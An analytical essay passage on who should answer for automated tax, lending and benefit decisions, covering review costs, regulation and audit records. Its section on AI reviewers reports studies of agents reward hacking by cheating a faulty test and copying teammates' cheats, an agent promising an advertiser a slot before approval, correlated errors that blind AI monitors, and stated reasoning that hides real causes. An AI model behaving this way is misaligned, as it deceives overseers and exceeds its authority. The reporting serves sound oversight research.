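The compliance failure comes closest to Matthias's gap, because everyone did their part and the agent still went wrong. But the executive knew that agents sometimes ignore instructions, and the lender could have added a fixed rule that rejected any decision based on an outdated policy.

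## The argument for human accountability and the objections to it

American and British law already make some executives answer for figures that software produced. Whether people should remain accountable is a separate question. If a system made fewer mistakes than people and its owner paid for the remaining ones, employing a named person to answer for it might add expense but little benefit. The argument for human accountability has five premises.

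1. A system's own checks share its assumptions.
2. Changes in context make those assumptions false without warning.
3. So someone outside the system needs the duty and the power to notice errors and stop it.
4. That duty requires a party that can give reasons, be sanctioned and make repair.
5. At present, only people and the organisations they run can do this.

Therefore, people should stay answerable for automated decisions.

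The private school that left VAT off its fees fits all five. Its own checks passed, so only someone who followed tax law could have noticed the error and had the software corrected. HMRC will want an explanation, the missing tax and perhaps a penalty, and it can get them only from the school and the people who run it.

### The missing premise

It does not follow that a person must make each decision. The school's finance director could read the new law, have the rate changed on the right date and check 20 invoices afterwards, without approving any invoice before it goes out. To show that a person must also make the decision, the argument needs a sixth premise:

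6. For decisions of this kind, the accountable party can notice and stop errors only if a person weighs each case before the decision takes effect.

This is true of only some decisions. The school can correct a wrong invoice next week, but a bank may never recover a £90,000 payment to a fraudster. Someone could instead appeal to a moral premise, for example that a person accused of fraud deserves another person's judgement even if a machine would judge more accurately. That premise may be right, but the first five premises do not support it, because they concern only errors and how to correct them.

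Following the sixth premise can also take a lot of time. Suppose a tax authority receives 10,000 refund claims a week, and an officer needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes 1,667 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 42 officers. If the authority has only 20 officers, it falls behind by 5,200 claims a week, and after ten weeks a new claimant has to wait almost 11 weeks.

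People can be much slower than software. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, had 12 junior accountants do simplified accounting tasks. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while Claude Opus 5 finished each of its attempts in under ten minutes. Deciding on refunds and loans is different work, so these figures give only a rough idea of the delay.

Delay is a strong objection to having a person make every decision, but a weak objection to accountability. If the authority pays most claims immediately and has officers examine a random 300 afterwards, the review takes 50 hours and delays no payments. The authority could still hold the few claims where the money would be hardest to recover. A director who chose to hold all 10,000 would also have to answer for leaving families without their money.

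### Outside evidence and early warnings

The first premise is too broad, because an organisation can build checks that do not share its system's assumptions. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms and instructions into a program with a separate function for each line. Their system ran the program on returns with known answers, found the lines that came out wrong and had the model rewrite only those. They then tested the program on 51 returns that accountants had written and the model had never seen. When GPT-6 calculated returns directly, it got 38% fully right, or 66% with web search. The program it had written and repaired got them all right.

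The check worked because people had supplied the right answers. If Congress changed a deduction and nobody updated those answers, the check would treat a correct new line as a mistake and have the model rewrite it to match the old law. The premise should therefore be qualified to say that a system's checks share its assumptions unless someone supplies independent evidence and keeps it up to date.

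The second premise is also too strong, since new tax laws usually specify when they take effect. An agent that looks up current law before preparing each return could find many of them. But the warning is in the legislation rather than the system's own data, and some changes come with no public warning. For example, HMRC's managers moved the payroll check on Child Benefit claimants to after the suspension of payments. An agent could not have learned from searching the law that a wrong match would now stop a family's payments.

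### Machines that err less than people

People may fail more often than automated systems do. In the car-loan experiment in *Rise of the Machines*, the algorithm outperformed human underwriters by more at cut-offs where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Barton's accountants scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

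Results on harder work are more mixed. Barton simplified tasks from a harder benchmark. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on that benchmark's 160 full tasks. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 93 tasks every model failed every attempt. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), human experts followed instructions better than agents did, but some of the experts' forecasts used short historical averages despite visible trends.

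Models are also improving faster at some parts of a job than at others. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents into jobs at simulated organisations for a day, with other models playing their colleagues. Professionals did some of the same workdays, against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. The average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks, but by only one point on discretion and fairness, a difference that could be chance. When agents reasoned more, their failures to do something required fell by 30%, but their failures to hold back fell by only 10%. Holding back matters in finance, where an agent may have to wait for approval before it promises a refund.

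Suppose the objection is right anyway, and a lender's software wrongly refuses 1% of applicants where its staff would wrongly refuse 3%. With 200,000 applicants a year, the software makes 4,000 fewer wrong refusals but still makes 2,000. This is a good reason to let the software decide, but those 2,000 applicants still need someone who can explain the refusal and reverse it. The lender measured the 1% on past applicants, so someone also has to notice if the rate rises. The third premise would fail only if errors were so rare or so minor that watching for them wasn't worth the expense.

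### AI reviewers

The party outside the system could itself be an AI model, perhaps from another company. It would not get tired, and it could examine every decision instead of a sample. But it would help only if it makes different mistakes from the system it reviews.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven model families. They judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

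*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the pairs right, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

Those models are now old, but better ones may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. When one model checks another and both make the same mistake, nobody gets an alert. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a partial test that gives a model a claim and its opposite. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. But the test would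 miss a consistent error, such as always classifying a biscuit as a cake.

AI reviewers do much better when people tell them what counts as a failure. Barres and colleagues found that an AI judge using a checklist approved by people reached the same verdict as human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 simulated workdays. When they asked five models, without the checklist, whether an agent had handled each workday well, four objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed workdays. In one job, an agent offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, and the models accepted this in all 30 readings.

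Catching an error may not stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass the test. Agents in a team could see a record of their teammates' work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected.

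In a finance department, one agent might record unexplained differences as discounts to make the accounts reconcile, and other agents could copy the method from its log. Vaid's results do not show how likely this is, because all the tasks were programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and only two after a second warning.

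Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that AI agents in teams take less responsibility for the overall result. They had single agents and teams of nine build a program to identify hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. For the three models with the largest gaps, the share of cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower with the teams' programs than with those of single agents. For two other models, the difference was five points or less.

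Agents in teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give every agent a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. The experiments used only Claude models.

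This remedy supports the third premise, because it gave one party both the duty and the power to intervene. It also shows that an AI agent can do much of the work of noticing problems and stopping them. But the agent could not have compensated a patient's family, and whoever set the two conflicting goals would still have had to explain that choice.

### Firms, insurers and named people

A company can pay compensation even though an AI reviewer cannot, so it may be enough for the company to be liable and insured, without holding a named person accountable. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that ordinary tort, contract and corporate law can deal with the liability that autonomous software creates.

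This objection is compatible with the fifth premise, which allows organisations to be answerable. A wronged customer may well prefer a claim against a company that can pay to one against a manager who can't. An insurer could also act as an outside reviewer, because it loses money when the system fails and can charge more for an untested system.

However, liability covers only the losses that people claim. Suppose a software fault costs a bank's customers £6 million a year, but they claim only a third of it. The bank pays £2 million a year, or £10 million over five years. If correcting the fault costs £12 million, the bank saves money by leaving it alone, while its customers lose £30 million. An insurer that pays only for claims has the same incentive. People who are refused a loan because of a faulty score rarely learn of the fault, so they are especially unlikely to claim. Regulators can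 change the bank's incentive by fining it, and the FCA bars firms from insuring themselves against its fines.

Making a firm liable also does not make it anyone's job to look for errors. Metro Bank was responsible for monitoring its customers' transactions throughout, yet its financial crime committee dropped the rejected records from its minutes. At HMRC, no senior official had to approve the changes to the Child Benefit checks. A named manager might have missed both problems, so these cases only suggest that naming someone helps. For small, visible losses that customers can easily claim, the firm's liability is probably enough.

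### Answering without control

If a named person has this job, it may be unjust to punish them for what a machine does. A head of lending, for example, cannot know in advance which of 200,000 applicants the software will wrongly refuse. Baum and colleagues would still require that person to answer for the refusals, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

They compare this to management, where a manager sets a subordinate's goals and limits beforehand and assesses the results afterwards. But a manager can ask a subordinate whether they understand why a task matters, and correct them if they do not. This is less reliable with an AI agent, so the person in charge has to write down the purposes and limits in advance. Luck also affects the outcome, because two executives could take the same precautions and have only one of their agents fail.

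On the fairest reading of the fourth premise, its three requirements apply under different conditions. The head of lending can owe applicants an explanation and a correction for every wrong refusal, but should be punished only for their own conduct, such as ignoring complaints or skipping tests. If the head of lending has no power to switch the software off, punishing them for its errors makes them a moral crumple zone. In that case, the company should either give them that power or hold whoever has it accountable.

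### Whether software could answer for itself

The fifth premise may not stay true. A language model can already write reasons for a decision, and a company without human owners could perhaps hold the money for compensation. Fagan notes that under a model US law, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 days without members, but that this rule is not mandatory.

Vaid notes that a model's stated reasoning can omit the actual causes of its behaviour, so written reasons are not enough. People also give false reasons, but a court can question them under oath and punish them for lying. Making software respond to sanctions is harder still. A fine changes an ordinary company's behaviour because people stand to lose from it. In a company with nobody behind it, someone would have to design the agent to avoid fines, and that designer would be an obvious person to hold accountable. If software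 could one day do all three things without such a person, the fifth premise would be false and the argument would fail.

### Whether oversight will erode

Fagan also argues that directors could remain formally in charge but have less and less to check. The example is a company whose software prepares tax returns and scans the tax code for new rules. The directors have to decide whether to let the software update itself or have human tax specialists double-check its changes. Once the software is better than the specialists, the directors could probably fulfil their duties without the double-check. They would only have to ensure that the software stayed better than people, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. The law already lets managers rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust, and nobody expects an accountant to check a calculator's arithmetic by hand. Human monitoring also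 becomes redundant once machines are better at it.

Much of this is persuasive, since people who check a system more accurate than they are can add more errors than they remove. But the comparison with a calculator is weak because tax law changes, unlike the rules of addition. Someone also has to establish that the software is still better than people, which is harder if the company has dismissed the specialists needed for the comparison. And a tax inspector will judge whether a return is right, even if a specialist would have made more mistakes.

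Fagan argues that directors could check less and remain accountable. US corporate law requires directors to be human, and Fagan expects responsibility to stay with human managers and owners as long as the software can be traced to them. Directors could therefore stop reviewing individual updates, but they would still have to choose the evidence they rely on and keep the power to switch the software off. They risk eventually knowing too little to use that power.

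### A system that always wrongs the same group

Suppose a lender's staff wrongly refuse 6% of its 10,000 applicants, spread evenly across groups. A new system wrongly refuses only 3%, but they all belong to one group of 1,000 people, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories.

| Wrong refusals | Staff decide | System decides | Staff decide for the group, system for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
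| Group of 1,000 | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| Other 9,000 | 540 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 60 |

The system halves the number of errors, but a member of the group now has a 30% chance of a wrong refusal instead of 6%. Applying again does not help, because the system would refuse the same person every time. If two employees judged a case independently instead, the chance that both would wrongly refuse it would be 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%.

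A director who saw only the overall error rate would approve this system, so the duty in the third premise must include checking who bears the errors. Once someone has noticed the pattern, it may be easier to correct than the staff's errors, because one assumption about short credit histories could explain all 300 refusals. The lender could also have staff decide the group's applications, which would leave 60 wrong refusals in total. Doing so requires a lawful way to identify the group, which is harder if its members share a race rather than a short credit history.

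Real models show milder forms of this problem. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes a simple experiment in which a language model recommended interest rates for otherwise identical applicants labelled Black or white. The rates differed by race, but the gap narrowed at credit scores above 650. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) examines small models that generated reasons for refusing real US mortgage applications. When the neighbourhood on an application was changed from white to minority, the models added reasons, most of which the real lender had not given. This only slightly affected how well their reasons matched the lender's, and today's best models are much stronger than those tested. Still, a lender that checked only overall accuracy would miss both patterns.

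### An official who signs everything

Suppose a program produces 200,000 penalty notices in a year, and a tax official signs them all without reading any. The official accepts all the blame and promises to resign and repay the victims if anything goes wrong. The program then wrongly charges 2% of the taxpayers £100 each.

The 4,000 victims have a named person to blame, but that person cannot explain why the program penalised them. Repaying them would cost £400,000, more than most officials could afford. If the official resigns and a successor signs next year's notices in the same way, the error will continue. The official can be sanctioned, but meets neither of the other two requirements in the fourth premise. The arrangement may be less unfair to the official because they agreed to take the blame, but their agreement does not help the taxpayers. Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish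 a role that someone actually carries out from one that an organisation has only formally assigned.

Now suppose a different official signs nothing but has staff examine 300 random notices a month, reads the complaints and has a budget for repayments. This official made none of the 200,000 decisions but can find out why the 4,000 charges were wrong, stop the program and return the money. Only the second official can meet the duty of accountability, even though the first official's name is on every notice.

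## Which decisions a machine may take alone

Whether a person should read a penalty notice before it goes out depends on how much harm an error would do, how often people would catch it, and whether anyone could undo it afterwards. Accountability does not settle the question, because an official can be accountable for 200,000 notices without reading each one.

### When review is worth its cost

If *e*₀ is the software's error rate, *e*₁ the error rate after human review, *H* the average harm of an error and *C* the cost of reviewing one case, review pays when

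(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *H* > *C*

Suppose human review costs £8 a case and cuts errors from 2% to 1.2%. If an error costs £500, review prevents £4 of harm a case, which is less than it costs. If an error costs £5,000, review prevents £40 of harm a case and is well worth doing. It breaks even when an error costs £1,000. The 1.2% must include any errors that reviewers introduce into correct results, and the £8 should include the cost of delay, such as when a refund waits a week for an officer.

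Whether a machine may decide alone can differ between cases in the same batch. Suppose a tax office has 10,000 returns, and an error would cost £500 in 9,000 of them and £5,000 in the other 1,000. Reviewing all the returns costs £80,000 and prevents £76,000 of harm. Reviewing only the 1,000 where errors cost more costs £8,000 and prevents £40,000 of harm.

*H* should also include losses that customers never claim back. A bank that leaves them out will review too few cases.

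### Where the test fails

The test depends on the error rate, which nobody knows after a change in the law or the data. In the example, reviewers catch 40% of errors. If they still do so after a new tax law, reviewing the £500 cases saves more than it costs once the error rate passes 4%. But the office cannot tell whether the rate is now 2% or 10% until people have examined some cases.

An average also counts every harm as a sum that can be repaid. If a bank wrongly blocks a family's £18,000 deposit and the family loses its builder, money does not bring the builder back. The bank can limit the software to a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding the payment for an hour while a person decides. Letting every payment through would not solve the problem, because a payment to a fraudster may also be irreversible.

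A single fault can also affect every case. An error rate of 2% across 10,000 cases may mean about 200 unrelated mistakes, or a one-in-50 chance that a fault makes all 10,000 wrong. At £500 an error, the expected loss is £100,000 either way, but the single fault would cost £5 million if it occurred. Reviewing every case to guard against this is wasteful, because a reviewer who has seen the same mistake 50 times learns nothing from the next one. The office could instead release 100 results, pay £800 to have someone examine them, and hold the other 9,900 until that person is satisfied.

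Finally, some decisions have no correct answer from which to calculate an error rate. Under section 163 of *The Fiscal Code of Germany*, a tax office may lower a bill if charging it in full would be "inequitable under the circumstances of the individual case". Two careful officers could disagree about this without either being wrong. Software can collect the facts for them. The authority could turn a common ground for leniency into a fixed rule and have a program apply it, but it would still need a person to judge hardships that nobody foresaw.

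With these exceptions, the test gives an allocation like this one.

| Decision | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| VAT code on a £1,200 invoice under settled law | Software, with samples checked later | An error is small and easy to correct |
| The first invoices after a change in the rate | Software, with a person checking a batch before release | The error rate is unknown and one fault would affect them all |
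| Small loan to an applicant far below the risk cut-off | Software | Review would cost more than it saves |
| Holding a suspicious payment for an hour | Software | A person can still release it |
| Stopping a family's benefit | A person, after notice to the family | The harm comes before any correction |
| Penalty for deliberate evasion | A person | Someone has to judge intent |
| Waiving interest because of hardship | A person | The law asks for discretion |

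The table does not put loan refusals in one row because the harm they cause varies too much. A refused applicant may get the same loan elsewhere the next day, or may lose a house.

### How Germany sorts tax returns

Germany has used a rule of this kind in tax since 2017. Under section 155(4) of *The Fiscal Code of Germany*, tax offices may assess, correct and cancel tax fully automatically unless something about a case calls for an official to handle it. They therefore need no special justification to automate, and the law focuses on when a return must go to an official instead.

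A case can leave automated processing when the authority's own risk system selects it. A country report from the University of Antwerp describes a machine-learning model that sorts taxpayers by risk to select returns for audit. Section 88(5) of the code sets conditions for such systems. Officials must examine the cases that the system selects, must be able to select others themselves, and must fully examine a sufficient number chosen at random. The authority must also review the system regularly.

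The taxpayer can also ask for an official to process the return. The return must contain a field for information that calls for this, and an entry there counts as a reason for an official to step in. The finance ministry revised this field in a circular of 29 December 2025. According to *New codes in tax return forms*, a client note from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, "field 500" now appears in the VAT forms for 2026 and the income tax return for 2025. A taxpayer enters one of four codes and sends an explanatory letter.

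| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The taxpayer could not declare some relevant facts | Returned goods not yet sorted by tax rate |
| 2 | The taxpayer knowingly departs from the authority's view of the law | Treating a supply to another EU country as exempt without the buyer's VAT number |
| 3 | An official should look at the facts closely | An unusually large refund claim after a one-off investment |
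| 4 | At least two of these apply | A disputed exemption that the taxpayer also wants examined |

A company that fills in field 500 may wait for its refund until an official has finished reviewing the claim, whereas an automated refund can go out without an official. Suppose a manufacturer buys a machine for €1 million plus €190,000 VAT and claims the VAT back. If it enters code 3, the official takes eight weeks, and the company borrows at 6% in the meantime, the wait costs about €1,750. That cost may be acceptable, since the risk system could have picked out such a large claim anyway, but it could be far too high for a small company that needs the €190,000 to pay wages. Grant Thornton warns that waits will depend on how many taxpayers use the field and how many officials are available.

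The field also carries legal risk whether or not the taxpayer fills it in. Leaving it blank despite a known doubt can look like an attempt to hide that doubt. Entering code 1 amounts to admitting that the return is incomplete, so Grant Thornton advises taking legal advice first. Code 2 is safer, because a company that explains its different view of the law can generally defend itself against a charge of intentional evasion. But an official's review does not bind the authority, and a later audit may still reach a different result.

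This arrangement works well for cases the taxpayer knows are unusual. It would not have helped the shop that listed a biscuit as a cake, because nobody there had any doubt to report. The same problem arises if an AI agent fills in the return and does not recognise that a transaction is disputed.

German law also avoids the question that divided the Australian judges in *Pintarich*. Section 155(4) treats the decision as complete when the automated processing ends, so courts don't have to look for an official's mental process. Section 156 has its own cost test, which lets tax offices forgo an assessment if the cost of making and collecting it is out of proportion to the amount.

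### Rules for lenders and banks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as "high-risk". A lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its results and stop it. The Act does not require them to approve each loan. Its duties concern the system, and they add to the limits that GDPR Article 22 already places on individual decisions. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late.

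Categories are easy to apply but can leave out systems that do similar harm. The credit-scoring category excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so it would not cover software that blocks an honest customer's payment. The Act's preamble also excludes AI that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings from the high-risk category for law enforcement. An AI system that decides who keeps a public benefit is high-risk, but the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. That definition probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

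American bank supervisors look instead at how much depends on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011 and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank should judge a model's "materiality" by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A minor model may need only an entry in the bank's inventory and some monitoring. A model that sets the terms of every mortgage needs thorough testing and "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to have it changed. This resembles meaningful review, but the experts examine the model rather than each borrower.

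SR 26-2 excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it covers the hypothetical loan score but not the tax code on a desk. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Federal Reserve says a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but may face it for unsafe practices or breaches of law.

In the notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request does not seem to have appeared by early December. On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative AI and agents (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the American government's new name for AI, following an executive order in the autumn.

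The OCC's framework (2026) comes closest to the cost test because controls can increase with the consequences of a failure. Examiners may look at how much authority a bank has given a system rather than at how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists reversibility and the effect on customers among the factors. It also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. A bank might use an "in the loop" control for closing accounts and an "on the loop" control for holding card payments. The framework creates no new duties for banks,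 so its influence will depend on what examiners ask.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle a year later. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior managers should clearly assign accountability. Firms also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

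MAS lets each firm scale its controls to its risks and decide which decisions need a person. This flexibility suits a sector that includes both small advisers and large banks. Tan reports that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. Many banks will have designed their systems by then. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in June 2026 that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

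### When cases should go back to people

A decision that is suitable for a machine to take alone can become unsuitable within months, so the organisation needs to decide beforehand when to suspend the arrangement. SR 26-2 calls for monitoring of changes in products, clients, data and markets, and for extra analysis when a bank puts a model to a new use. According to Morrison Foerster's description of the OCC's framework, a bank may reassess a system after any material change and record when people must review its work or suspend it.

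These principles become useful when they are specific enough for software to apply. A tax department could give every rule in its system an expiry date and a legal source. When Congress changed the standard deduction in July 2025, such a system would have sent returns that relied on the old figure to a person until someone had updated and tested the rule. A new value in a data field could also send cases to a person, as could a change in when staff carry out a check. HMRC's decision to move the payroll check to after the suspension changed no data, so only a rule about changes in procedure would have caught it.

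Complaints can also trigger a stop if someone sets the threshold in advance. Suppose a system normally draws 20 complaints a week. If people complain independently of one another, chance alone will produce 35 or more in a week about once in 13 years. If a fault doubles the weekly average to 40, the count will reach 35 in about four weeks out of five. A threshold of 35 would therefore catch most such faults within a week or two and rarely stop a system that is working properly. It would miss faults that people do not notice, such as an underpaid refund, which is one reason to keep examining random samples.

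Someone must have the power to suspend the system when the trigger is met. A named owner should approve the system's purpose, any change to the system and its return to service. Britain's Senior Managers Regime already makes a person responsible for each area of a bank's business, though not for each system. The owner also needs protection from pressure to restart too soon, since a suspension may leave thousands of customers waiting. A bank can reduce that pressure by deciding beforehand which cases staff will handle first.

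### Records that outlast the model

A tax audit or a complaint may come years after a decision, when the system that made it no longer exists. Henry Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls the resulting shortage of evidence the "Verifiability Gap". If ρ is the amount of verification that a decision requires and *V* the amount that the surviving evidence allows, the gap is

*G* = max(0, ρ − *V*)

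The quantities in the formula are hard to measure, but it is useful for showing that a bank needs more evidence as it gives an agent more authority. Han distinguishes four levels of authority: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting alone. If an agent only summarises a loan file, an underwriter still makes the decision and can explain it, but if the agent refuses the loan on its own, the explanation has to come from the records.

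In Han's credit experiment, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, taking it across the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it. Lenders often cannot control such updates, because the company that hosts the model decides when to change it.

Four studies then examined different ways in which reconstruction can fail.

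| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Changes by the provider | An update can make past decisions impossible to recreate, even if the lender changed nothing |
| Arrangement of the agents | Results can look reproducible because the agents converge on generic decisions |
| Replaying old cases | A model that is stable today can still fail to recover earlier decisions |
| Real credit applications | A system can reproduce its results perfectly after losing the ability to tell cases apart |

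The last finding is a reason not to treat consistency as proof of quality. For example, a program that refuses every applicant will give the same answer each time an auditor runs it.

A lender should store what the agent received and did at the time of the decision: the applicant's data, the policy text it retrieved, each tool's reply, the score, the threshold and any human approval. Saving only the final answer is not enough. Fixing the version of a hosted model is a common precaution, but it does not preserve the whole environment in which the model ran. Guda and colleagues advise attaching one case number to every message, which would keep these records together.

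Han concludes that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. The experiments examine how reconstruction fails but do not test whether renewal prevents it, so they support Han's account of the problem better than this recommendation. Renewal could also become a formality if a provider updates its model every month and a committee approves each update in five minutes.

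Lenders can reduce the problem by giving the agent a smaller part of the decision. An agent could read bank statements and enter the figures, and a fixed formula archived by the lender could then approve or refuse the loan. An auditor could check the figures against the statements and rerun the formula years later. The malha tests, in which an AI model transcribed scans and fixed rules handled the remaining steps, suggest that this division of work can also be accurate. It would suit decisions that need no judgement beyond reading documents.

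Lim (2026) reports in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that MAS has been working with the industry on safeguards for agents. So far, there is much more advice on how banks should control agents than evidence on which controls work.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

A good record helps the person affected only if they learn of the decision in time. Suppose a benefits authority flags 100 families, of whom 61 are entitled to their payments of £26 a week. If the authority gives four weeks' notice before suspending any payments, it pays the 39 ineligible families a further £4,056, some of which it may recover, but the 61 entitled families have a chance to reply before they lose money. Notice is less suitable when a warning would defeat the purpose, such as when a fraudster could empty an account overnight. In those cases, the authority can act first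 and promise a review within hours.

To dispute a decision, people also need to know how it was made. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a consumer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. The consumer asked the agency how it had reached its result.

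The judges held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

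The invented loan model allows this kind of explanation. The bank could write that the applicant's estimated risk was 10.9% because of a missed payment, that it would have been 4.7% without one, and that the bank automatically approves loans with an estimated risk below 5%. An applicant whose payment failed while they were changing banks would then know what evidence to send. With an AI agent, the bank would have to rerun the case with one fact changed, and the result would be of little use if the model had changed since the original decision.

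A clear explanation can still describe a wrong decision. The lender whose agents used an outdated limit could truthfully tell the applicant that 38% was above the 35% limit they applied. The applicant would discover the mistake only if the lender also published its current limit.

Appeals can correct some errors at lower cost than reviewing every decision. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 200 errors, reviewing them all at £8 each costs £80,000 and corrects 80 errors. Suppose instead that half of the 200 people wronged appeal, along with 100 people whose decisions were right, and that a thorough review of each appeal costs £80. The 200 appeals then cost £16,000. If officers correct 80% of the 100 errors among them, they also correct 80.

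But an appeal comes after the harm, and it does nothing for the other 100 people wronged. An authority that relies on appeals should therefore look for other people affected by the same error whenever one appeal succeeds. Australia's welfare department did not do this when a tribunal set aside individual Robodebt debts. The reviewer must also look at new evidence, since rerunning the same program on the same data would only repeat the decision.

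### Independent review of tax algorithms

Individual appeals are a poor way to find out whether a tax authority selects people fairly, because a taxpayer whom the software chose for an audit sees only their own case. The authority also has a reason to keep its exact risk rules secret, since people who knew them could adjust their returns to avoid triggering them. German law forbids publishing details of the risk system if that would endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax.

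The Dutch tax authority used a system to select childcare allowance applications for closer checks, and one of the system's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. Each family could have shown that its claim was valid without learning why officials had selected that claim for checking.

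An outside reviewer with confidential access could examine such a system without publishing its rules. The reviewer could test it on invented taxpayers who differ only in nationality, compare error rates between groups, and check whether officials examine enough randomly selected cases. A public report could give the results but leave out the thresholds. Public auditors already do some of this. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, only three met all its basic requirements.

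Australia's Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions across government. A permanent body could build expertise and re-examine systems after each major change, whereas a one-off audit may cover a system that the authority soon replaces. The body would need the power to demand data and publish its findings. It is less clear that the body should also be able to block a system, because it may be reluctant to criticise systems it has approved, and waiting for its approval could delay an urgent correction. Tax authorities could instead be required to pause a system when the body finds serious harm, unless a minister publicly explains why it should continue.
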